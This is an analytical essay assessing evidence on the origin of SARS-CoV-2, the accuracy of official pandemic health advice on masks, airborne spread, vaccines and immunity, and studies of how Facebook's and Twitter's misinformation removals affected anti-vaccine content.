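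China has also withheld staff health records and safety audits from the Wuhan laboratories. This looks suspicious, but China has been almost as secretive about the market, where the trade in wildlife was illegal, and a government could want to hide what happened at either place.

The secrecy makes the two hypotheses hard to compare. Researchers can find evidence of an animal origin in swabs, genomes and patients' addresses, whereas most evidence of an accident would be in the laboratories' own records. SAGO calls an animal origin the hypothesis best supported by the available data, which is an important qualification given the secrecy. The animal case is still stronger, because it rests on where the virus was in December 2019, while the laboratory case mostly shows that an accident could have happened.

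### The "Proximal Origin" paper

In March 2020 *Nature Medicine* published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2", by Kristian Andersen, Andrew Rambaut and three other scientists. They argued from the genome that nobody had engineered the virus, which was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. They also wrote that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. That claim was too strong, because a genome can't show whether the first person infected with a natural virus caught it through the animal trade or in a laboratory.

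Congressional investigators later obtained private messages from early February 2020 in which some of the authors took the possibility of a laboratory escape much more seriously. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee suggested that something other than science had influenced the paper's conclusions. SAGO described this as speculation and found no new evidence about the virus itself in the subcommittee's report.

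Four of the five authors replied in a 2025 University of Sydney essay, *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic*. They deny that officials pressured them to promote a natural origin or rewarded them with grants, and they complain that critics quote their private discussions selectively. They say they seriously considered a laboratory origin in 2020 and still do.

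Scientists often change their minds within a few weeks when working quickly on a new problem, so the messages don't show that the authors were dishonest. But in the essay they recall concluding that the virus "very likely" came from animals, which is milder than what they published. A platform employee who read the paper in 2020 would have seen only the confident version and could not have known how recently its authors had been unsure.

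### Official statements and their confidence

The first official statements mainly addressed whether the virus had been engineered. On 21 April 2020, the WHO said all available evidence suggested that the virus came from animals and was not made or manipulated in a laboratory, according to Manila Bulletin's *Coronavirus was not manmade or genetically modified* (2020). Nine days later, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Statement on Origins of COVID-19* (2020) said the US agencies agreed with the "wide scientific consensus" that the virus was "not manmade or genetically modified". The agencies had not ruled out a laboratory accident, a distinction PBS made in its headline, *U.S. intel concludes virus not manmade, still studying lab theory*.

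A joint WHO-China mission investigated the origin of the virus in early 2021. Its March report rated an animal origin through an intermediate host "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The team had very little evidence for such a strong conclusion about the laboratory. It had visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology but did not physically inspect it, and relied on staff's verbal assurances about safety.

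The US intelligence agencies were more careful when they reported to President Biden that August. All of them considered both an animal origin and a laboratory incident plausible. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, thought an animal origin more likely, with low confidence. One agency thought a laboratory incident more likely, with moderate confidence, and three could not decide.

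In these reports, confidence describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the conclusion. An agency can think an accident more likely than not but have low confidence because its evidence is thin or contradictory. People often lose such details when they repeat the findings. Even SAGO, summarising the 2021 assessment, wrote that all the agencies agreed the virus had not been engineered, although two had declined to judge.

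The 2021 assessment also makes Facebook's ban look less justified. When Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made in February 2021, it had good official support, because the US government had said without qualification that the claim was false. Six months later, most of the same agencies had only low confidence that it was false, although they had learned more about how such viruses evolve naturally. The claim was probably false, but a flat ban implied much more certainty than the agencies had.

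By 2023 the agencies' views had shifted a little. ODNI reported that the National Intelligence Council and four agencies still favoured an animal origin. The Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident with low confidence, and the FBI did so with moderate confidence. The CIA and one other agency remained undecided.

In January 2025, the CIA changed its position and said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). It based this on a new analysis of intelligence it already had, and said that both explanations remained plausible. Senator Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the finding and said it was time "to make China pay".

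If no other agency has changed its position since 2023, five of these bodies lean towards an animal origin, three towards a laboratory origin, and one is undecided. This count is a weak guide to where the virus came from, because the agencies work from much of the same evidence. They attribute their disagreement largely to how they weigh that evidence and interpret the gaps in it.

In April 2025 the American and Chinese governments both published accounts that were much firmer than this. The White House published a web page, *Lab Leak* (2025), whose full title calls a laboratory leak "The True Origins of Covid-19", although none of the US agencies that favoured a laboratory had more than moderate confidence. In a white paper, China's government blamed imported frozen goods and declared its part of the search finished. SAGO found no new evidence in the white paper.

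An AI assistant that draws its answers from US government websites could therefore find that the White House is certain about where the virus came from, while the intelligence agencies are not.

SAGO published its own assessment that June. It found that the weight of the available evidence suggested an animal origin. It could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident, and it found no scientific support for deliberate manipulation. In a news release, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" (WHO, 2025). His statement was fair to the laboratory hypothesis, but it left out SAGO's finding that the evidence leaned toward an animal origin.

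SAGO's members did not all agree. One resigned two weeks before publication, and three others, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to appear as authors. A fifth stayed on but objected to evaluating the possibility of a laboratory accident at all. IPS (2025) quoted an outside critic who said the report added "almost nothing" to what independent investigators had already found.

Further official claims in 2026 have not settled the question. In June, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released hundreds of pages of documents and accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, of steering intelligence agencies away from the laboratory hypothesis. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* reported that the documents "reveal" this, while The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard accuses Fauci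 of orchestrating COVID cover-up* treated it as an allegation. If she is right, the agencies' earlier reports deserve less trust, but his influence would not be evidence of where the virus came from.

In late July the White House again argued for a laboratory origin, according to Khollam (2026), in *White House reignites COVID-19 lab leak debate with explosive claims against Fauci*. It cited poor safety at the Wuhan institute, which the intelligence agencies also found, but its other arguments are weaker. It said the virus has a feature "not observed in nature", presumably the furin cleavage site, but other coronaviruses have such sites. It also cited the sick researchers, whose illnesses the agencies consider uninformative, and said every infection goes back to a single introduction into humans, which Pekar and colleagues consider highly unlikely.

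### What an accurate answer would have been

Official statements about where the virus came from have changed a great deal since 2020, but a careful answer would have changed much less. For each date, the table lists such an answer in one sentence, alongside a firmer claim from about the same time.

| Date | An accurate one-sentence answer | A firmer claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | It probably came from an animal, and its genome shows no clear sign of engineering, but nobody knows how it first infected people and a laboratory accident is possible. | "Proximal Origin": no laboratory-based scenario is plausible |
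| March 2021 | An animal origin still looks more likely, but nobody has found the animal or independently checked Wuhan's laboratories, so an accident remains possible. | WHO-convened mission: a laboratory incident is "extremely unlikely" |
| December 2026 | Nobody knows for certain: the published evidence favours an animal origin, possibly through the wildlife trade, but US intelligence agencies disagree and China has withheld records that could help confirm or rule out an accident. | White House: a laboratory leak is the "true" origin |

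## Trials and follow-up studies: how accurate official health advice was

Platforms deferred to health authorities on masks, vaccines, immunity and the origin of the virus. In August 2021, YouTube suspended Senator Rand Paul for a week over a video in which he said most over-the-counter masks don't work. Whether a policy based on official guidance removed falsehoods or reasonable disagreement depends on how accurate that guidance was.

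Officials were right about the most important point, that vaccination would protect people against severe illness and death. Their advice was least accurate in early 2020, on masks and on how the virus spreads. Some of their other advice was right at first but became outdated, so judging it means considering both the evidence they had at the time and what researchers found later.

### Masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, used Twitter to tell people to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" at keeping the general public from catching the virus, but that health workers who couldn't get them would be at risk. A week later Anthony Fauci said on television that people had no reason to walk around in a mask. On 3 April the CDC reversed the advice and recommended cloth face coverings in public.

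The main new fact was that people could spread the virus before they had symptoms. The evidence on masks themselves had barely changed. A review published that May pooled ten randomised trials of masks against influenza and found no significant reduction in transmission. But a trial, especially a small one, can find no clear benefit even when there is one. Adams could have said that nobody knew whether masks worked. He also had a good reason to ask people not to buy masks, because hospitals were short of them, but the shortage wasn't evidence that masks don't work. Fauci acknowledged in June that officials had worried about supplies.

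Two trials tested masks during the pandemic. In spring 2020, researchers in Denmark asked half of about 6,000 volunteers to wear surgical masks outside the home. Over a month, 1.8% of the mask group caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of the others. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial could not rule out a sizeable benefit. It also measured only whether masks protected the wearer, not other people.

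Jason Abaluck, Mushfiq Mobarak and colleagues ran a much larger trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh, with about 342,000 adults. They handed out free masks in half the villages and encouraged people to wear them. About 42% of people in those villages wore masks, compared with 13% in the others. The share of adults who had symptoms and a positive blood test was about a tenth lower, at 0.68% compared with 0.76%. Surgical masks accounted for most of the benefit. Cloth masks, the kind the CDC had recommended, had no clear effect.

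Since most people in the mask villages still didn't wear masks, the trial measured the effect of promoting masks, which is smaller than the effect of wearing one. If the benefit rose in proportion to use, universal mask wearing would have prevented about a third of these infections, but the trial can't confirm that.

Tom Jefferson and colleagues reviewed 78 randomised trials of measures from handwashing to quarantine in the 2023 update of *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, published by Cochrane, an organisation known for strict summaries of medical evidence. *Does equipoise exist for masking children for COVID-19?* counts 17 trials in the review's analysis of masks, only three of them about COVID-19. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to laboratory-confirmed infections,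 and called the data on N95 respirators, which filter air more thoroughly, "very uncertain".

Many commentators took this as proof that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading "inaccurate and misleading" and said the results were inconclusive and were about promoting masks. She had a point, because few people in several of the trials wore their masks consistently. But the review's own sentence is about *wearing* masks, so its readers weren't entirely to blame.

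Researchers also disagree about which studies should count. *Masking for COVID-19 and other respiratory viral infections* defends Cochrane's reliance on randomised trials because other studies are more open to bias. For example, people who choose to wear masks may also avoid crowds. *Effectiveness of face masks for reducing transmission of SARS-CoV-2* describes a review by Roger Chou and colleagues that included both kinds of study and found low-to-moderate-strength evidence that masks prevent infection in the community.

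*After Action Review of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), the final report of the Republican-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, goes much further than Cochrane. It puts the value of masks at "approximately zero" and says, "There is just no evidence that they make any difference. Full stop." The second quotation is from an interview with Jefferson, but the review includes it among its own findings, with a footnote to a 2011 article. The review also says the trials took place during the pandemic, although most were conducted earlier.

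The subcommittee's criticism of the CDC's own claims is better supported. In September 2021 the CDC published a study of schools in Arizona and announced, on television and at the White House, that schools without mask mandates were over three times as likely to have outbreaks. Some schools in the study had been closed for part of it, and the researchers did not adjust for vaccination. Officials said much less about an earlier CDC study in Georgia, in which schools that required students to wear masks had 21% fewer cases, a difference that could have been due to chance.

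A modest benefit from masks fits the evidence best. Fauci said roughly this in 2023, when he told the New York Times that across a whole population masks work "at the margins — maybe 10 percent".

### Airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the WHO stated as fact on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It said the virus travelled mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which were too heavy to hang in the air. On that theory, people should keep about a metre apart and wash their hands. If the virus also floats in much smaller particles, called aerosols, it can build up in a badly ventilated room and infect someone across the room.

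There was already reason to doubt the WHO's claim. Eleven days earlier, researchers had reported that the virus stayed infectious in laboratory aerosols for at least three hours. On 10 March, 61 people had attended a choir practice in Washington State, and 53 of them probably or certainly caught the virus. Neither finding proved that aerosols were an important route of transmission, and newspapers did not report the choir outbreak until the day after the WHO's post. But the laboratory result alone should have kept the WHO from flatly denying airborne spread.

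Part of the trouble was that hospital staff reserve "airborne" for diseases such as measles, which spread over long distances and call for respirators and special rooms. Respirators were scarce, so using the word for COVID-19 would have been expensive. But the WHO's post was for the general public, who would have taken "not airborne" to mean that the air was safe. In July 2020, 239 scientists urged health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO accepted that month that it couldn't rule out airborne spread, but did not use the word plainly until late 2021.

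The mistake affected hospitals too. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that early infection-control guidance was "flawed" because it assumed spread by contact and did not consider how far aerosols contributed, as summarised in *We coped, but only just* (2026). Clive Beggs, who wrote *An expert report on the physical sciences underpinning Covid-19 transmission* (2024) for the Inquiry, had testified against the droplet theory. CATA, an alliance that campaigned for airborne precautions and also gave evidence, says the Inquiry's report vindicates its main objectives, which it does on the central point of airborne spread.

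### Protection against severe illness and death

The advice to get vaccinated was initially based on better evidence than almost any other official advice. In Pfizer's trial, about 43,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo. Eight people in the vaccine group developed COVID-19, against 162 in the placebo group, which gave the figure of 95% effectiveness. Moderna's trial, with about 30,000 people, recorded 30 severe cases, all in the placebo group.

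Neither trial was big enough to measure an effect on deaths. But in February 2021 Noa Dagan and colleagues in Israel matched nearly 600,000 vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people and found 92% fewer severe cases after the second dose. Later studies found that protection against severe illness faded more slowly than protection against infection. Officials were right that the vaccines protected against severe illness, and this remained true as new variants appeared.

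### Estimates of deaths averted

How many lives the vaccines saved is much harder to say, because nobody can observe a world without them. The best-known estimate comes from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They modeled how the virus spread in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and adjusted the model to match each one's reported deaths. When they ran it again without vaccines, it produced 14.4 million more deaths in one year. The estimate rose to 19.8 million when they used excess deaths instead. Excess deaths are those above the number expected in a normal year, so they also include deaths that countries failed to record as COVID-19.

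John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues estimated in 2025 that COVID-19 vaccines averted only 2.5 million deaths from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. They placed about 1.1 million of those before the Omicron variant appeared in November 2021, a period that roughly matches the year Watson and colleagues studied. The Watson estimate for that year is thirteen times as high.

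Ioannidis and colleagues did not model the spread of the virus. They divided people into groups by age and multiplied four numbers for each. In simplified form:

$$L = N \times P \times F \times E$$

$L$ is the number of lives saved in a group, and $N$ is the number of vaccinated people in it. $P$ is the share of those people who would have caught the virus without a vaccine, $F$ is the share of those infections that would have been fatal, and $E$ is the vaccine's effectiveness against death.

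An invented example shows how sensitive the result is to its inputs. Suppose that, without vaccination, 20% of a million people in their sixties would have caught the virus and 0.5% of those infections would have been fatal. A vaccine that prevents 75% of those deaths saves 750 lives. If the infection rate is instead 40%, the fatality rate 1% and the vaccine's effectiveness against death 90%, it saves 3,600 lives, almost five times as many, though no input has more than doubled.

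This explains most of the gap. For the period before Omicron, Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that only 20% of vaccinated people would otherwise have caught the virus, and that vaccines prevented 75% of deaths. They think Watson and colleagues assumed too high a death rate among older people and relied on effectiveness figures measured soon after vaccination, before protection had faded. The formula Ioannidis and colleagues used also leaves out people who never caught the virus because someone else was vaccinated. Watson and colleagues count the indirect benefits of vaccination, but these make up only about a fifth of the 19.8 million deaths they estimate vaccines prevented.

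Watson and colleagues' estimate has a different weakness. Their model of a year without vaccines assumes that people would have mixed as much as they really did, but many countries lifted restrictions in 2021 because so many people had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, governments would surely have kept more restrictions in place, so the model probably overestimates how many people would have died. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for this.

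Regional studies suggest that 2.5 million is too low. A study of 34 European countries and territories estimated that vaccines had saved about 1.6 million lives there by March 2023. *Estimated Deaths Averted in Adults by COVID-19 Vaccination* (Savinkina, Weinberger and colleagues, 2024) estimated about 1.2 million for selected countries in Latin America and the Caribbean up to May 2022. Those two figures add up to 2.8 million without the United States or any of Asia. They are also uncertain, and 2.8 million is within Ioannidis and colleagues' range. The true number is probably several million, but below the 14.4 million that officials often quote. Peter Marks, then head of vaccines at the US drug regulator, told Congress that vaccines had saved over 14 million lives "conservatively", according to House Oversight Democrats (2024).

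Both teams' estimates mean vaccination was a great success, but they differ in what they imply for individuals. EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* reports Ioannidis and colleagues' result as one death averted for every 5,400 doses. Watson and colleagues' lower estimate works out to about one for every 385. Ioannidis and colleagues also found that people aged 60 and over accounted for 90% of the lives saved, and children and teenagers for 0.01%. Even a rare side effect could therefore matter to a healthy teenager's decision about vaccination.

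### Whether vaccinated people could spread the virus

On 29 March 2021 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said on MSNBC that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". That day the CDC had published a study of 3,950 health workers and other essential workers who swabbed their noses every week. Full vaccination had cut infections, including those without symptoms, by 90%, so vaccinated people were then much less likely to infect anyone. But a tenth of the infections expected without vaccination still occurred, and a CDC spokesperson corrected Walensky within days.

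Fauci repeated the claim in May, after the correction, saying that a vaccinated person becomes "a dead end to the virus". On 1 May, the CDC had also stopped counting infections among vaccinated people unless they led to hospital treatment or death. This made it harder to notice if protection against infection was weakening.

Protection fell that summer, when the Delta variant became dominant. After the Fourth of July holiday, an outbreak in Barnstable County, Massachusetts, produced 469 known cases, three quarters of them in fully vaccinated people. Even when a vaccine works, most cases can be in vaccinated people if most people are vaccinated. Suppose that 90 of 100 people at a party are vaccinated and that the vaccine halves their risk, from 20% to 10%. Nine vaccinated people and two unvaccinated people would fall ill. The more important finding was that vaccinated people with Delta could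 carry as much virus as unvaccinated people. On 27 July the CDC again advised vaccinated people in many areas to wear masks indoors.

Vaccination still reduced spread. Using English contact-tracing records, David Eyre and colleagues found that infected people who had received two Pfizer doses were 68% less likely than infected unvaccinated people to pass on the earlier Alpha variant, and 50% less likely to pass on Delta, though the effect faded within about three months.

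Walensky told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic in 2023 that she had been "speaking in generalities". Fauci told it a year later that the vaccines did prevent infection at first, though "not a high effect", and that nobody had known how quickly that protection would fade. The subcommittee calls the officials' statements gross exaggerations and says the protection was "mild" even at the start. Walensky did exaggerate, but 90% protection isn't mild, and Fauci's later account understates how well the vaccines prevented infection in early 2021.

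### Heart inflammation in young men

On 27 April 2021 Walensky said that the CDC had looked for signs of myocarditis in more than 200 million doses and found none. Israel's health ministry was already investigating 62 cases, mostly in young men after a second dose. On 23 June the CDC's vaccine advisers heard that myocarditis was probably linked to the Pfizer and Moderna mRNA vaccines. US regulators added a warning two days later.

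Eight weeks is quick for such a rare effect, and no trial of 40,000 people could have found it. Matthew Oster and colleagues analysed US reports and found the highest rate in boys aged 16 and 17, at about 106 cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine. Most patients under 30 went to hospital, and 87% of those had recovered from their symptoms by the time they left. The reporting system can miss cases because it relies on doctors and patients to send them in. Researchers in four Nordic countries avoided this problem by using national health records. Among men aged 16 to 24, they found 4 to 7 extra cases per 100,000 after a second dose of Pfizer's vaccine and 9 to 28 after Moderna's.

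The CDC argued in June 2021 that the benefits of vaccination outweighed the risk of myocarditis. It estimated that a million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29 would cause about 40 cases of myocarditis and prevent 560 hospital admissions and six deaths. That was a fair comparison for someone who had never had the virus, at the infection rates of the time, but it was little help in judging the balance for a boy who had already recovered from COVID-19.

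Officials also often said that the virus caused myocarditis more often than the vaccines did, which was true for most people. In English data on men under 40, however, Martina Patone and colleagues found about 97 extra cases per million after a second Moderna dose and 16 per million after a positive test. Sweden, Denmark and Finland restricted Moderna's vaccine for young men in October 2021. The United States kept offering it to them, and in February 2022 the CDC suggested a longer gap between doses, partly to reduce the risk. Officials by then acknowledged the side effect, but the problem was that they gave much the same advice to people whose risks differed a lot.

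### Immunity after infection

The CDC advised people who had recovered from COVID-19 to get vaccinated, and the federal vaccine mandates of late 2021 made no exception for prior infection. Many other countries accepted a recent infection as equivalent to vaccination.

There was early evidence that infection protected people. In January 2021, scientists at the La Jolla Institute for Immunology reported that 95% of about 200 recovered patients still had immune responses up to eight months later. An immune response in a blood sample doesn't guarantee protection, but studies in England and Israel that year found that recovered people and vaccinated people caught the virus at similarly low rates. In January 2022, the CDC itself published data from California on the Delta wave. Case rates were about 6 times lower among vaccinated people, and about 29 times lower among unvaccinated people who had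 recovered, than among people who had been neither infected nor vaccinated.

In *The Lancet* in 2023, Caroline Stein and colleagues combined 65 studies from 19 countries and found that past infection protected people at least as well as two doses of an mRNA vaccine. After 40 weeks, protection against reinfection was still about 78% for pre-Omicron variants but only 36% for Omicron. Protection against severe illness stayed high for every variant.

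The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic is right that US policy gave too little weight to immunity from past infection, but it makes the evidence look older than it was. It dates a study from Qatar to February 2020. Its own footnote gives the date as February 2022, and the study's title mentions Omicron, a variant first identified in November 2021. The subcommittee also says that officials "completely ignored" recent recovery, although the CDC let people skip quarantine for three months after an infection.

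Advising recovered people to get vaccinated was defensible, since most studies found that a dose added some protection. Relying on infection for immunity was a bad plan for anyone at high risk, because the infection itself could kill them. But by late 2021 there was little scientific basis for a mandate that treated a recovered nurse as if she had no immunity.

### Honest mistakes, overconfidence and steering

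Officials went wrong in different ways. Sometimes they made a reasonable judgment that later evidence overturned, sometimes they sounded surer than the evidence allowed, and sometimes they chose what to say for its effect on people's behaviour.

| Official position | How it held up | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Masks are not effective for the public (February 2020) | Wrong when made | Overconfidence, and a wish to save masks for hospitals |
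| The virus is not airborne (March 2020) | Wrong when made | Overconfidence |
| The public should wear masks (April 2020) | Right but later overstated | Overconfidence about the size of the benefit |
| Vaccines prevent severe illness and death (from December 2020) | Right | Nothing important |
| Vaccinated people don't carry the virus (March 2021) | Overstated, then overtaken by Delta | Overconfidence |
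| No sign of myocarditis (April 2021) | Overtaken within two months | Mostly an honest mistake |
| Recovered people need the same doses as everyone else (2021) | Right that vaccination helped, but overstated | Probably a preference for one simple rule |

Fauci gave the clearest example of steering. In December 2020 he told the New York Times that he had raised his public estimate of how many people needed immunity to stop the virus, partly because polls showed that more Americans were willing to be vaccinated. Nobody knew the true threshold, so each of his estimates was defensible. But people who heard the estimate rise would have thought it reflected only a change in the science, when it also reflected his view of what the public would accept.

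In August 2021 the US drug regulator tried to discourage people from taking ivermectin, a drug for parasites, to treat COVID-19 by tweeting "You are not a horse." The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic calls this misinformation, because doctors also prescribe ivermectin to people. The regulator was right to discourage its use for COVID-19, and large trials later found no benefit. But the tweet misleadingly implied that ivermectin was only for animals, which gave people who already distrusted the regulator a valid complaint.

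Officials' best defence is that they couldn't wait for better evidence. People needed to know in March 2020 whether to wear a mask, and the results from Bangladesh came out in 2021. Saying nothing would also have affected what people did. This defence is strong for myocarditis, which researchers could only find by monitoring millions of people. It is much weaker for the flat statements about masks, airborne spread and vaccinated people, because officials could have said something more accurate on the same day. Adams could have written that nobody knew whether masks helped the public and that hospitals needed them more. Walensky could have said that vaccinated people were about 90% less likely to catch the virus. Robert Redfield, who ran the CDC under Trump, told the subcommittee that officials must have the courage to say when they don't know.

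Franker advice might have persuaded fewer people. The subcommittee argues instead that exaggeration discouraged people, and cites a survey in which 23% of respondents gave doubts about protection against infection as a reason for skipping a booster. The survey doesn't settle the matter, because those respondents may simply have noticed that boosters didn't reliably prevent infection.

### Where the inquiries agree and differ

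The subcommittee's Republican majority adopted its 520-page report on 4 December 2024 at a 13-minute meeting. Raul Ruiz, the senior Democrat, entered objections from Fauci and the health department at the meeting, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Business Meeting* (2025). Democrats had published their own 60-page report. The Independent's *Democrats blast Republicans for ‘fueling a political agenda’ with Covid report* says they accused Republicans of playing down how well masks worked and of undermining trust in health officials. Scripps News reports that the two sides also disagreed about vaccines and social distancing. Both sides wanted trustworthy officials to give the public clear medical guidance, but they disagreed about who was to blame for the lack of it.

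The inquiries agree more about vaccines than the politics would suggest. The Republican majority says vaccines "undoubtedly saved millions of lives" and calls them "largely safe and effective", while asking for better monitoring of side effects. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Inquiry, counts vaccines among the pandemic's "success stories" in her *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*. According to Garden Court North Chambers, she also found that distrust of authority and false information online had both put people off vaccination.

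The Republicans say that science did not support the US vaccine mandates at all. The UK Inquiry's criticism is narrower. According to The Independent's *Covid-19 inquiry latest* (2026), it found that the decision to require care workers to be vaccinated was "political" and not led by clinical advice.

The UK Inquiry says hospital guidance gave too little weight to airborne spread, which left some staff with inadequate equipment, while the House majority says US officials asked the public to wear masks too much. Both could be right, since a well-fitted respirator on a hospital ward is a very different measure from a cloth mask on a schoolchild. A platform that banned criticism of official mask guidance would have removed both complaints.

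In 2022, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, then under Democratic control, found that a CDC briefing on 25 February 2020 had angered President Trump, and that the White House took over the agency's communications about the virus the next day. It also found that Trump's appointees had tried to alter the CDC's scientific reports and block their publication. Platforms that deferred to the CDC in 2020 were therefore relying partly on what the White House allowed it to say.

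## Platform data: what the removals achieved

Officials were right that COVID-19 vaccines prevented severe illness and death, so a policy that persuaded more people to get vaccinated would have saved lives, even if it also removed some true statements. Several research teams have used data from Facebook and Twitter to look for such an effect. The platforms clearly took down many anti-vaccine posts, but there is much less evidence that this reduced the attention people gave to anti-vaccine material.

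### Facebook's vaccine rules

*The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) followed 216 pages and 100 groups that mostly discussed vaccines, about two thirds of them anti-vaccine. The posts came from CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that covered public pages and groups.

The researchers chose 15 November 2020 as their dividing line. Three days later Facebook removed one of its largest anti-vaccine pages, and on 3 December it announced it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers used the previous year's posts to forecast what would have happened without the new rules, then compared the forecast with what happened up to February 2022. They did the same for pro-vaccine pages and groups, because anything that affected all discussion of vaccines should affect those too. Engagement means likes, comments,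 shares and other reactions.

| | Posts compared with forecast | Engagement compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 51% lower | 27% lower, with a plausible range from 72% lower to 90% higher |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 28% lower | 22% lower |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 68% lower | 33% higher |
| Pro-vaccine groups | No clear change | No clear change |

This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. The range for anti-vaccine pages is so wide that engagement could have fallen by more than half. Engagement in anti-vaccine groups did exceed the forecast, but the forecast was based on a year in which almost nobody could get a COVID-19 vaccine, and people had far more reason to argue about vaccines in 2021. Comparison with pro-vaccine groups should have shown how much of the rise was due to that, but there were only eight such groups, and the rise in anti-vaccine groups was not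 statistically significant compared with them. The study does show that Facebook removed a great many posts without producing a large, obvious fall in engagement.

The most likely explanation is that people who wanted this material sought it out. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, smaller sites that Facebook's moderators did not control, became about three times as common. A simulation fitted the data best when the audience for a removed page moved to the remaining pages. Some people may also have moved to private groups, but Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, told Tech Policy Press that it would be hard to say how many without Facebook's own data.

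By February 2022, 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages and 12 of the 102 pro-vaccine pages had disappeared. Facebook may have removed some of the 12 pro-vaccine pages by mistake or for breaking unrelated rules, but the count doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Figures on wrongful removal are generally poor. Meta restored 1.3 million posts on appeal, about 5% of what it removed under its COVID-19 rule, but that figure includes only mistakes that somebody challenged and doesn't show how many of the posts were about science or medicine.

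### Twitter with its rule and without it

Twitter announced in December 2020 that it would remove false claims about the vaccines, and in March 2021 it began suspending accounts that kept posting them. For *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues collected more than 400 million tweets and sorted the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom.

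The best-known American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of vaccine tweets than earlier trends predicted, but other sceptical communities more than offset this shortfall. Sceptical communities' combined share of the vaccine tweets in the sample rose from roughly a quarter to about 60% by the end of 2022, and retweets of their posts rose from about one per 500 followers to one per 200.

The researchers describe these as associations and don't claim that the rule caused the increase. But they think it very unlikely that the rule worked and an outside event hid its success, because that event would have had to coincide with Twitter's changes, affect only the sceptics, and last for two years. This argument is not fully convincing, because the sceptics' share rose gradually, so its cause did not need to match Twitter's dates. Vaccine mandates gave sceptics something new to protest about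 in late 2021, while many vaccinated people had presumably lost interest, so the sceptics' share might have risen even faster without the rule.

Twitter stopped enforcing the rule on 23 November 2022, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, which let researchers study what happened when enforcement ended. In *Auditing the impact of social media’s policy shift on anti-vaccine discourse*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify 13,458 vaccine tweets from the week before and the week after. The odds that a tweet was anti-vaccine rose by 60%, which works out to an increase from roughly 43% of tweets to roughly 55%.

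The anti-vaccine documentary *Died Suddenly*, which came out that same week, may explain part of this. The most widely shared anti-vaccine tweet that Li and colleagues list promoted the film and asked Musk not to censor it. Fierce Healthcare mentioned the film at the time as another possible cause, but thought Twitter would probably have blocked posts about it under the old rule. If so, the rule change added to the film's effect, and nobody can neatly divide the increase between them.

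Li and colleagues checked whether a few viral tweets had produced the result. They excluded 30 tweets that people had shared at least 50 times, along with all their retweets, which together made up 40% of the data. The increase among retweets was then no longer statistically significant, but the increase among newly written tweets got larger. A few popular posts are therefore less likely to explain the whole increase, though people who had just watched the film could also have written new tweets. The study is decent evidence of a short-term increase, but it covers only a week before and a week after, has no other platform for comparison, and can't show whether the increase lasted.

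### Effect per view and number of views

Removals may also have achieved little because they targeted posts that few people saw. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much different kinds of Facebook links had lowered Americans' willingness to get vaccinated. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they reasoned that a story can change behaviour on a large scale only if it is persuasive and many people see it.

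The researchers measured persuasion with two experiments, which VaccineNation summarises. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and said before and after how willing they were to get vaccinated. Seeing one false claim lowered willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the second, 10,122 people went through the same procedure with 90 widely shared articles, many of them accurate. The only feature that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. After the researchers accounted for that, whether the headline was false made no clear difference.

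They then used these results to predict the effect of all 13,206 popular vaccine links on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and combined the predictions with Facebook's data on views. In simplified form:

$$\text{effect per user} = \frac{\text{number of views} \times \text{effect per view}}{\text{number of users}}$$

Links that fact-checkers had flagged got 8.7 million views on Facebook, which had about 233 million US users. That is one view for every 27 users. At 1.5 points per view, the average effect is about 0.06 points per user. *Study*, CIDRAP's news summary of the paper, reports a similar figure of 0.05.

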